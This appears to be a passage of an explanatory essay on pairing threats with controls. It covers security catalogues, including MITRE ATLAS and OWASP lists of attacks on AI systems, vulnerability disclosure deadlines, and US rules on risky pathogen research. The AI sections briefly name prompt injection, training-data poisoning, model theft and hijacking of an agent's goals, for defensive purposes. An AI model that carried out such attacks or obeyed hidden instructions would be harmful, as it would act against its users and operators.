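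Bergeron and Bah also show how defenders can use the mapping against a dual-use tool. Pacu is a free program for exploiting badly configured accounts on Amazon's cloud service, and both security testers and criminals use it. Defenders can list the ATT&CK techniques that Pacu carries out, such as stealing stored passwords and adding new login credentials to an account, then look up the controls that disrupt each one and a short explanation of how each control helps. Criminals already have the tool, so defenders have much more to gain from this list than attackers do.

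The Center's method for mapping controls records only whether a control may prevent a technique, not how often it succeeds. Bodeau and colleagues, who made a related mapping, call the effects they list "testable hypotheses" and acknowledge that the links depend partly on the analyst's experience and interpretation. It is sensible to read the links in any of these mappings as hypotheses, and other researchers have studied how well the listed controls cover real attacks.

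Mappings also go out of date. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and the control catalogues change too. *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2024) reported that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping for Amazon's cloud service was more than three years old when the team updated it, and that MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480 in that time. The 2026 cloud mapping uses version 17.1 of ATT&CK, while the Center's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* already includes version 19.0. Jon Baker, the Center's director of research and development, warned in Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* that mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain". The Center has committed to regular updates, but a company that keeps using an old download could believe it is covered against attacks that its mapping doesn't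 include.

### Catalogues for AI

MITRE ATLAS applies the design of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. Its techniques include poisoning a model's training data, stealing a model by querying it repeatedly, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. ATLAS also lists mitigations for these techniques and case studies of attacks. Because the field is young, some entries describe methods that only researchers have tried, and MITRE has added a filter for maturity.

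OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes shorter lists for developers. Its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* covers programs built on large language models, and each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and recommends ways to prevent or limit them. For prompt injection, the first entry, OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists, but still recommends measures such as restricting what the model can access and having a person approve risky actions. This is more useful than listing no control or implying that the controls always work, because developers learn that the controls are partial and can plan for some attacks to succeed.

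A separate OWASP list, published in December 2025, covers AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or running code. It includes risks such as attackers changing an agent's goals, misuse of the agent's tools, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Short lists are easy to remember, but each entry has to cover many different attacks. A control that stops one form of tool misuse may do nothing against another that falls under the same entry.

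NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is broader. It describes 12 risks, including help with making weapons, false statements, privacy violations and harmful bias, and suggests just over 200 actions, labelling each with the risks it concerns. Many of the actions involve writing a policy, measuring a problem or assigning responsibility. These are reasonable steps, but measuring how often a model makes false statements doesn't make them rarer. A reader who counts every labelled action as a control would overestimate how much protection the profile offers.

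The idea of pairing threats with controls also appears outside catalogues. AI developers tie capability thresholds to safeguards, and US policy requires risk mitigation plans for some biology projects.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read email, answer customers and edit records. The company lists six threats and five controls and, for each threat, marks the controls that would help.

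| Threat | Human approval of risky actions | Two-step login | Separate files for each customer | Review of add-ons | Watermark on AI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| One customer sees another's data | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Assistant deletes records by mistake | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Thief uses a stolen staff password | – | Yes | – | – | – |
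| Tampered add-on runs malicious code | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Flood of requests blocks the assistant | – | – | – | – | – |

Five of the six threats have at least one control, so:

coverage = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 83%

The empty row shows that nobody has dealt with the flood of requests. The company can easily close this gap by limiting how many requests each user can send, which raises coverage to 100%.

The watermark's column is empty because it helps against none of the six threats. Before dropping it, the company should find out why it is there. A law may require labels on AI-generated images, and serving a policy like that is a valid reason for a control under the Common Criteria. The watermark may also address a threat that the company forgot to list, such as criminals passing off the assistant's images as photographs. If neither applies, the company can drop the watermark and save the money.

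The matrix also shows which threats depend on a single control. If staff got into the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, separate files would still limit the damage from hidden instructions, but nothing would stop the assistant from deleting records by mistake. If this happened before the company added the limit on requests, real coverage would fall to 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, but the table would still show 83%.

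The company could also improve its score without adding a control. If it merged the stolen password and the flood of requests into a single threat called "abuse by outsiders", two-step login would count as a control for the merged row. Coverage of the table's five remaining threats would then be 100%, but the assistant would be as easy to flood as before. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers can also see the rows and how the author chose them.

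### Threats with no known control

Strictly requiring a control for every threat could suppress some of the most important warnings. A researcher who finds a threat but no defence may leave the threat out, which hides the danger, or list a weak control such as "raise awareness", which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

Prompt injection shows how such a rule could do harm. When programmers described the problem publicly in September 2022, nobody had a reliable fix, and OWASP still could not identify one in its 2025 list. If the programmers had waited for a complete defence, developers would have spent years connecting language models to private email and company databases without knowing the risk. Because the warning was public, developers could choose to keep sensitive data away from these models.

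Avoiding a danger is itself a control. Under the Common Criteria, moving an asset out of reach counts as a way of removing a threat, and people can often protect themselves by not using a risky product or by disconnecting it, as a company can with a chatbot. Threats with no control are therefore rarer than they first appear. They are most common where people can't withdraw from the danger, as in a pandemic.

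For threats with no known control, supporters of pairing propose an explicit "none known" entry. The threat then stays in the catalogue and counts as uncovered, and researchers can see that it needs a defence. The entry is more useful if it also records what people have already tried and when someone will review it. Otherwise "none known" may remain in the table long after somebody has found a control.

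An entry that would help attackers too much if made public can go to a restricted audience instead. Suppose a laboratory discovers mutations that would let a virus escape every existing vaccine. The public catalogue could state that the vaccines might fail and that no replacement exists, while vaccine makers and health agencies receive the list of mutations. Security teams already share sensitive warnings in a similar way using the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender labels a document red for named recipients only, amber for organisations that need to know, green for a wider community, or clear for everyone.

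Restricted circulation has risks of its own. Even the short public entry is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it reveals that an escape is possible. The restricted version can leak, and a leak becomes more likely as more people receive it.

Whether to publish a threat that has no known control depends heavily on where the threat came from. MITRE can publish its six hard-to-prevent techniques at little risk, because ATT&CK records what attackers already do and those techniques use ordinary features of the system. But if researchers worked out a threat themselves, attackers might first learn of it from a public "none known" entry.

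## The case for waiting until a fix is ready

Coordinated disclosure applies the pairing rule over time. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, then publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The public learns of the threat and its control together if the maker fixes the flaw before the deadline, and otherwise learns of the threat without a control.

By 2007 even Schneier, a leading defender of full disclosure, accepted that makers should get a head start on a fix, and the usual deadline later became 90 days. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, and the AI developer Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines because, with AI, they no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for months. Their rules differ in important ways, and some of the people who must write the fixes object to short deadlines altogether.

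### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose one of Anthropic's models is checking a free software library that other programs use to open pictures. It finds that a malformed picture makes the library write data outside the memory reserved for it. An attacker might use this to run code on the computer of anyone who opens the picture.

A flaw found by a model is only a candidate at first, since some of the flaws models report aren't real. Anthropic passes many candidates to outside security firms, which reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic's public dashboard also lists a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's details that reveals nothing about them. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one listed.

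On day 0, the report goes privately to the library's maintainer, the person responsible for the code. A good report explains how to trigger the flaw, suggests a patch and gives the date of publication. Project Zero (2019) put a notice of its 90-day deadline in every report it sent. The maintainer acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, and writes or corrects the patch. Testing the patch may take longer than writing it, because a hasty fix can break other programs. On day 20, say, the maintainer releases a new version.

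Few people install such a library themselves. They own a phone or a photo program that contains a copy of it, and the product's maker has to adopt the fix and send out its own update. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the delay between the library's fix and the maker's adoption of it the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero now announces the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw, so that companies that depend on the product can prepare.

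The flaw also needs a name that everyone can use. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public serial number for a flaw. CVE-2026-5194, for instance, identifies a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that made it possible to forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. Administrators use these numbers to check whether their systems contain known flaws. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory, and some release a fix without one. Their users may then install the update late because nothing marks it as urgent.

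Publication often happens in two stages, first a short advisory telling users to update and then the full technical details, sometimes with code that triggers the flaw. The details let other researchers check the fix and look for similar mistakes elsewhere, but they also save attackers work.

Each step depends on people at the previous one passing the news along, which they don't always do. In spring 2026 the finders of Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Linux computer take full control of it, published working attack code. Kroah-Hartman explained afterwards that the kernel security team's job ends when a fix enters the main source code, and that the team announces nothing to anyone. Companies that package Linux for customers therefore can't rely on the team to tell them which of its many fixes are urgent.

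### Why there is a deadline

Without a deadline, the maker decides when the public learns of a flaw, and may decide never to disclose it. This was the problem with private reporting in the 1990s. A deadline sets the publication date in advance, so the researcher doesn't have to judge each maker's reasons for delay. It works only if makers believe the researcher will enforce it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions where publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale, but the team has granted only five in 12 years. The exceptions include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

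The price is that researchers will sometimes publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. Schneier's invented figures show when this price is worth paying. Each week, a secret flaw causes 2 units of danger, a published but unfixed flaw 20, and a patched flaw 1. Consider makers who would leave a secret flaw unfixed for the whole 100 weeks, and give them a deadline of 13 weeks:

| What happens | Calculation | Total danger |
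|---|---|---|
| No deadline, never fixed | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Fixed just before the deadline | 13 × 2 + 87 × 1 | 113 |
| Published at the deadline, never fixed | 13 × 2 + 87 × 20 | 1,766 |

On these figures, the deadline does more good than harm only if fewer than about 5% of such makers ignore it. If AI helps attackers find secret flaws more easily, so that each flaw causes 10 units a week instead of 2, the three totals become 1,000, 217 and 1,870, and the deadline is worthwhile even if 47% of makers ignore it. The case for deadlines therefore depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw by themselves and how likely the maker is to respond, both of which vary from one piece of software to another.

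Some makers never answer. The maintainer may have lost interest years ago, or the address in the documentation may no longer work. From January 2027, if a maker hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, a body that puts finders in touch with makers. Anthropic will publish when the normal deadline expires. CPANSec, which handles flaws in the public archive of modules for the Perl programming language, assigns a CVE identifier before it contacts the author. If the author doesn't reply, it may describe the problem on the module's public issue tracker.

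Publication can still lead to a fix in such cases. The developers of GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, have found that people outside the regular team sometimes try to repair a flaw once it has a CVE identifier (GNOME, 2026). If nobody does, users can at least stop using the program.

### The policies of November 2026

From 2021 Project Zero followed a rule called "90 + 30". A product's maker had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a replacement, "Full X", on 13 November. Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes the details X days after it reports the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. X is currently 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

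Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, it cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 if the flaw is of high or critical severity, and to 45 otherwise. If a fix arrives in time, Anthropic will usually wait another 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details. Both organisations keep a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

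The table shows the day on which details would come out under each rule, counting from the private report and assuming no extensions.

| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 40 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before 13 November 2026 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
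| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 65 | 85 | 90 |
| Anthropic, from 2027, high or critical | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, from 2027, other flaws | 50 | 70 | 45 |

Under its changed policy, Project Zero waits longer to publish details of flaws that makers fix quickly. Details of a flaw fixed on day 20 used to come out on day 50 and now come out on day 90, unless the maker asks for earlier publication. The main tightening of the policy begins in February.

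Both organisations cite rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, as a reason for the change. Anthropic based its old policy on the assumptions that rediscovery was unlikely and that people wrote fixes at human speed. It now sees more rediscovery as models improve, and models can also help write fixes.

### Should serious flaws come out sooner?

Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time for every flaw. Project Zero reasons that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not whether attackers will find it.

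Silvanovich's point is correct, but it doesn't quite settle the question. Exposure is probability multiplied by loss, so an attacker who finds a secret flaw does more harm if the flaw is serious. But publishing a serious flaw before there is a fix also does more harm. Severity therefore makes both waiting and publishing more dangerous, and gives no clear reason to choose 30 days over 45. The better argument for Anthropic's distinction is that it helps maintainers decide what to fix first. Somebody with ten reports and one free weekend should start with the worst flaw, and staggered deadlines encourage this, whereas a single deadline makes a minor flaw as urgent as a critical one.

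The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard includes many that Anthropic or others have rated low or medium. Project Zero's approach also avoids arguments over ratings. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gains 15 days.

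### Should details wait after a fix?

Anthropic wants users to have time to install a fix before attackers can read exactly how the flaw works. It may shorten the 30-day wait if the details are already public, or extend it if the fix is unusually hard to deploy.

Project Zero has abandoned this kind of delay. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and attackers can now use language models to work out from those changes what the flaw was and how to exploit it. Silvanovich considers it "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they see the patch. On that assumption, withholding the explanation protects nobody and may lead users to think they can safely put off the update.

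Project Zero's other reason is that a fixed date takes less administration, because both sides can automate it. Under the old rule, the team had to agree with the maker on whether each flaw was fixed, which often took several rounds of messages. Agreement is getting harder to reach as makers try measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

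The fixed date also changes what a maker gains by finishing a fix early. Under the 90 + 30 rule, users had 30 days to install a fix whether the maker finished it on day 5 or day 89. Under a 30-day version of Full X, a fix on day 5 leaves users 25 days to install it, and a fix on day 29 leaves them one day.

The better policy for users probably depends on the software. Attackers watch every change to a web browser or the Linux kernel, and Kaufman described an outsider who worked out a serious Linux flaw from its patch during what was meant to be a quiet period. Project Zero's assumption is sensible for that kind of software. Far fewer people read the changes to an obscure library, and a detailed public explanation could attract attackers who would otherwise never have looked. Anthropic, which had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects by early November, has more reason to keep the delay.

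### Should the change be gradual?

Project Zero consulted the makers that receive most of its reports before it settled on a timetable. They worried that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws while companies were still speeding up their procedures. They also expected the deadline to make their engineers put flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones from other sources. And some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline that was impossible for them. Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still has some benefit in the short term, so the deadline will fall in two steps over almost 14 months.

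Anthropic is making the whole change at once, about six weeks after announcing it. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines. Some of its older reports of serious flaws are already past the 90-day limit, and it is giving the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws have already remained open past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

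Anthropic makes up for the sudden change with flexibility. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For critical infrastructure, or for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the maker. Project Zero has dropped its grace period along with most other special cases. Neither approach is clearly stricter, since a rigid rule with a year's warning may be easier to plan for than a short deadline with exceptions on request. Anthropic's new deadlines don't cover flaws that its AI finds and no person has reviewed, and Zorz notes that the company hasn't said which deadline applies to them.

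### Objections from maintainers

Volunteers write much of the software these policies affect, and they may have to give up a holiday to meet a deadline that a company could meet by hiring engineers. In late 2025 an AI system at Google found 13 flaws in FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. One was in code for reading a video format from early versions of a 1990s computer game. Google reported the flaws with a 90-day countdown but no patches or money, and FFmpeg's maintainers complained of "CVE slop", according to *The CVE stigma* (2026). The maintainer of libxml2, another widely used library, resigned over the workload of security reports.

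GNOME's experience suggests that more time doesn't always help. Michael Catanzaro, who has tracked its security reports since 2020, found that almost all maintainers either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never fix it. The rest of the 90-day deadline was wasted, so GNOME shortened it to 30 days in August 2026. Sebastian Pipping (2026), a software developer, objected on a public security mailing list that one project's habits are a poor guide to others', and that several reports can arrive at nearly the same time. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied that Catanzaro had claimed that very few flaws were fixed between day 31 and day 90, and that most of those still open after a month went public unfixed anyway, not that most flaws were fixed within 30 days.

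That is a good argument for GNOME's deadline, but Pipping is right that it may not apply to other projects. A project whose maintainers regularly take 60 days to finish a fix would lose a lot from a 30-day limit. Few projects seem to publish records of how long their fixes take.

The Linux kernel's developers treat flaws found with AI as public. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, also thinks secrecy matters much less than it did, since attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws. On this view, the scarce resource is the time of people who can tell real flaws from false ones.

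Holt (2026), who maintains a small project, answered that a model could find a flaw in a small project, but that this doesn't mean anyone is looking for one. Holt didn't expect 90 days but asked for a few, since even a fix written by AI needs testing before release. Colleagues of Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, argued that running these models is slow and expensive, so the claim that anyone can find the flaw amounts to saying that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

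Stanley worried that secrecy had become too much work. There were so many reports to handle in private that people were accidentally revealing flaws before fixes were ready. Making a report public lets more people help fix the flaw. Stanley still decided to keep private handling for the cases that need it, and several other projects have also chosen a middle course. GNOME rejected immediate publication as unkind to maintainers. In April 2026, CPANSec cut its usual wait from 28 days to 14. Some Perl authors disliked the change, but CPANSec treats the date as a recommendation and gives more time to authors who ask.

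To ease the load on maintainers, Anthropic includes a patch where it can and agrees on a pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. This helps only up to a point, because somebody still has to check the patches. Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by early November. Obenour (2026), another contributor to the mailing list, expects maintainers to receive more fixes than they can review, even if companies pay them. Obenour would prefer to remove whole classes of flaws by rewriting programs in languages that prevent memory errors, or to run old programs in isolation, where an attacker who takes one over can do little harm. Rewriting is a huge job, and existing maintainers may not want to do it.

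### When a government finds the flaw

All these rules assume that whoever finds a flaw wants it fixed. Intelligence agencies and police often want it left open, because they can use it to enter a foreign network or read a suspect's phone. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to get a flaw fixed or leave it open. "Equities" are different agencies' interests in the outcome. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017.

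Under the charter, an agency that obtains a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object, and specialists then try to settle any dispute. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, whose members represent ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The board looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

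The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and asks the board to weigh four kinds of consideration:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix.
- Intelligence, police and military use: how valuable the flaw is, and whether the agency could get the same information another way.
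- Business: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- Foreign relations: how allies and other governments would react.

If criminals could easily find a flaw in equipment that most American hospitals use, the government should tell the maker. It is more likely to keep a flaw secret if the product is used mainly by a hostile army. The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations, so harder cases depend on the judgement of the people deciding. If they choose disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider every year. They can also choose something in between, such as telling users how to protect themselves without explaining why.

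Critics often point to EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used it for about five years before thieves obtained it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, after the NSA warned it about the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry worm, which infected more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The victims were people who hadn't yet installed the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so, though the NSA would have lost years of intelligence whose value outsiders can't judge.

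The VEP also has gaps. Agreements with companies or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the normal review. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters. It didn't buy the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit for review. The VEP is also executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill to write it into law failed.

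Outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy. The government's first public figures showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but not how many it kept secret.

Other critics think the process discloses too much. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had both worked for signals intelligence agencies, argued in 2016 that reporting a flaw can expose past operations, because a foreign government can search its old records for signs that someone exploited the flaw. They also doubted that reporting a few flaws makes ordinary users noticeably safer when so many others remain.

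If AI makes rediscovery common, the case for disclosure becomes stronger, because the government is less likely to remain the only one that knows about a flaw. The yearly review also begins to look slow, since an agency could hold a flaw for 12 months before anyone reconsiders. Project Zero and Anthropic plan to publish after 30 days because they expect others to find the same flaws.

### Reporting exploited flaws in the European Union

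Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to tell the authorities about some flaws before a fix exists. The Act covers almost any product with software, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The duty applies when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, or when a severe incident affects the product's security. It doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody has yet exploited.

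ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

| Step | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Notification with a first assessment | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
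| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the 72-hour notification |

The maker files each report once, on an online platform. The report goes to the national incident response team, usually in the country where the maker is mainly based. That team passes it to ENISA and to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale, but can delay doing so in exceptional circumstances. The Act also requires reports from open-source "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free software for commercial use, to the extent that they help develop the software. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

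These reports are confidential, so the Act doesn't set a deadline for publication. Makers must separately inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. A company that hides an attack on its product can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under earlier private reporting, companies faced no comparable penalty for staying silent.

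The reports are dangerous because they give the authorities information about unfixed flaws that attackers are already using. In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that intelligence agencies might use such reports for spying, and that thieves might steal them. Supporters can answer that at least one attacker already knows about each flaw, so a leak would reveal less than a leak of flaws that only a government knew about. But it could still let many more attackers use a flaw that only one group had known about. Makers must send the early warning within 24 hours, when few will have a fix, so a leak would be most dangerous in the first days after a report.

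## The case for reviewing and banning research in advance

Coordinated disclosure works when somebody can write a fix, but nobody can patch a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, and a new vaccine takes most of a year at best. Supporters of prior review therefore want experts to examine the riskiest experiments before they begin and to forbid some of them. In July 2026 the US government adopted a strict version of this view when it barred federal money for a whole category of biological research.

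### Why review has to come first

A virus with new abilities may never exist unless a researcher makes it, unlike a software flaw, which already exists and which an attacker might also find. Once the virus exists, it creates three separate dangers, and waiting until then to review the research leaves fewer ways to prevent them.

| When someone steps in | Laboratory accident | Theft of the virus | Copying of the method |
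|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided, unless others have the same idea |
| After the experiment, before publication | May already have happened | Avoided from then on, if the laboratory destroys its samples | Less likely, if the team keeps quiet |
| After publication | May already have happened | Avoided from then on, if the laboratory destroys its samples | Too late to prevent |

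In 2004 two researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one. Health officials contained it by tracing and isolating contacts, which would have been much harder with a virus that spread as easily as influenza.

Researchers disagree about how likely a serious accident is. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter rules, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the risk of work on dangerous, transmissible influenza viruses. They calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which meant between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did this kind of research, put the risk many orders of magnitude lower.

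Estimates this far apart can't show whether a particular project is worth doing. Supporters of a ban see the uncertainty as a reason to stop, since a mistake could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk. But stopping would also mean losing useful research. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *High Risk Research* (2026) that experiments on potential pandemic pathogens had advanced knowledge of how the pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease.

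### The H5N1 dispute

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research showed how little reviewers can do at the end of a project. About 60% of the people known to have caught the virus had died, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

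The viruses already existed when the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity examined the two manuscripts. The board has up to 25 voting members, including microbiologists and specialists in law enforcement and scientific publishing, and it gives advice when the government asks for it, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It had no power to forbid anything, but in December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

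Officials hoped to give the missing details to people who needed them, such as health agencies in countries with infected poultry. But no system existed for deciding who qualified or for keeping the information secret afterwards. Experts who met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay. In March the board's members reconsidered. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

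The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, because it held that the methods fell under export controls. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments, and the halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The board's December warning, if it was right, came after two laboratories had already risked an accident. If the board was instead right in March, it had delayed useful papers for months. An earlier review might have avoided both problems if the reviewers could have foreseen what the experiments would produce.

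### From seven experiments to a ban

In 2004, well before the dispute, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiments that deserved discussion before they began. These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The Fink report relied mainly on scientists and their institutions to spot such work. It also proposed the advisory board that later judged the bird flu papers.

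The government turned the idea into policy in stages.

| Year | Research covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | Funding agencies review their own projects |
| 2014 | The same | Universities and other institutions set up review bodies |
| 2017 | Work expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | A federal department reviews the project before funding it |
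| 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Institutions review both kinds, and a department also reviews the second |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | A funding ban, plus independent review of borderline projects |

Between the second and third of these steps, officials paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted from October 2014 until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published rules for deciding which projects to fund. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

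Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the 2024 policy covered more experiments than the earlier ones but fewer than officials had proposed a year before. Lipsitch gave it an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted him as saying it was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about risky projects.

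Researchers had a year to prepare for the 2024 rules. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. Two days later, NIH withdrew its guidance on them and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). In June, NIH (2025) gave grant holders until the end of the month to check whether their existing projects were also DGOF research. Projects that NIH identified as possible DGOF research had to stop, a decision that many microbiologists disputed.

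### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. Government's policy bears the date 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. It uses a two-part test. First, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

1. Making the agent more harmful.
2. Disrupting useful immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective.
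3. Making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. Changing which species or tissues it infects.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
7. Creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or heavy trade losses for an important crop. An information hazard can also count. Research that meets both parts of the test is DGOF research, and no federal agency may fund it in the United States or abroad.

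The 2012 policy used nearly the same seven outcomes but applied them only to 15 agents and toxins. The new policy has no such list. Supporters have a good reason for dropping it, because a list can't include a virus that nobody has discovered. The 2012 list didn't even include a coronavirus, although SARS had caused an epidemic nine years earlier.

Dropping the list makes the first part of the test very broad. "Biological agent" covers any microorganism that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food. Microbiologists routinely add a gene for antibiotic resistance to bacteria to pick out the cells that took up new DNA. If they did this in a mild pathogen with an antibiotic that doctors use, the work would match the third outcome. Only the second part of the test would prevent a ban on it, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on how officials interpret "significant".

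#### DGOF and "potential DGOF" research

A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it after an independent body has checked that it doesn't meet the definition of DGOF research.

The two categories differ mainly in how likely a dangerous outcome is. DGOF research aims at such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of reaching it. An outcome counts as potential only if experts generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose experts put the chances that three experiments would produce a vaccine-resistant virus at 40%, 3% and one in a million. The first probably belongs in the banned category, the second needs review, and the third should be neither banned nor reviewed. But the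 policy gives no numbers, and sensible reviewers might disagree about an experiment with a 10% chance.

According to a footnote, some of this research helps to develop medical countermeasures, and readers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. A reviewer who thought a vaccine project valuable enough might therefore decide that it wasn't DGOF research. This makes the ban less absolute than its title suggests and more dependent on individual judgement.

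#### Mirror organisms

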